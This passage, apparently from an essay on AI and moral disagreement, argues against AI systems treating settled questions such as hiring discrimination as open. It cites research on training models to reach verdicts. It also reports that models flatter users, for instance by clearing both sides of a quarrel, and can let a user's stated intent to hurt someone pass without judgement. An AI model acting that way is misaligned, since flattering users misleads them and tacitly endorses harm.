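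Withholding judgement is worst when a user says he intends to hurt someone. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that he may take silence as approval. The paper also uses pairs of stories in which each side of a quarrel gives its own account and asks who was in the wrong. A model that clears both narrators is probably flattering them. Of the methods compared, the paper's training method produced models that did this least often, and on these stories it did not make them noticeably more likely to blame both sides. A model can therefore be trained to consider several views and still reach a verdict.

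### Settled moral questions

If a system gave an Overton response (one that presents the range of reasonable answers) whenever raters disagreed, any large enough group of them could reopen a moral question. For example, if 20% of raters approved of refusing to hire Roma applicants, the system might present discrimination as one of several reasonable positions. Even if it then criticised discrimination, it would still have treated it as a position worth considering.

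In February 2025, OpenAI conceded in its Model Spec that the model "may remain neutral on topics some consider morally wrong or offensive" (Urdiales Antelo, 2025, *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Now Has Fewer Limits and More Freedom*). The company argued that an assistant should help humanity, not shape it. But presenting a question as open also shapes opinion, since a user who is told that reasonable people disagree about discrimination is misled about which views are reasonable.

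The limit discussed earlier excludes any label that depends on denying other people equal standing, so the model would not treat discrimination in hiring as an open question. It could still explain that some employers discriminate and what reasons they give, because describing a view differs from recommending it as an option. Students of history and people who want to argue against the view need such descriptions.

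Past societies were sure of moral views that now seem terrible. A chatbot in 1950 that treated the wrongness of homosexuality as settled would have reflected most people's opinion and helped to keep it in place. This is a good reason not to let a majority, however large, decide which questions are settled, but a weaker reason to keep every question open, because the people who suffered under those views were usually people whom society had denied equal standing. A model that treats a question as settled can also give its reasons, so that a user who disagrees can argue with them.
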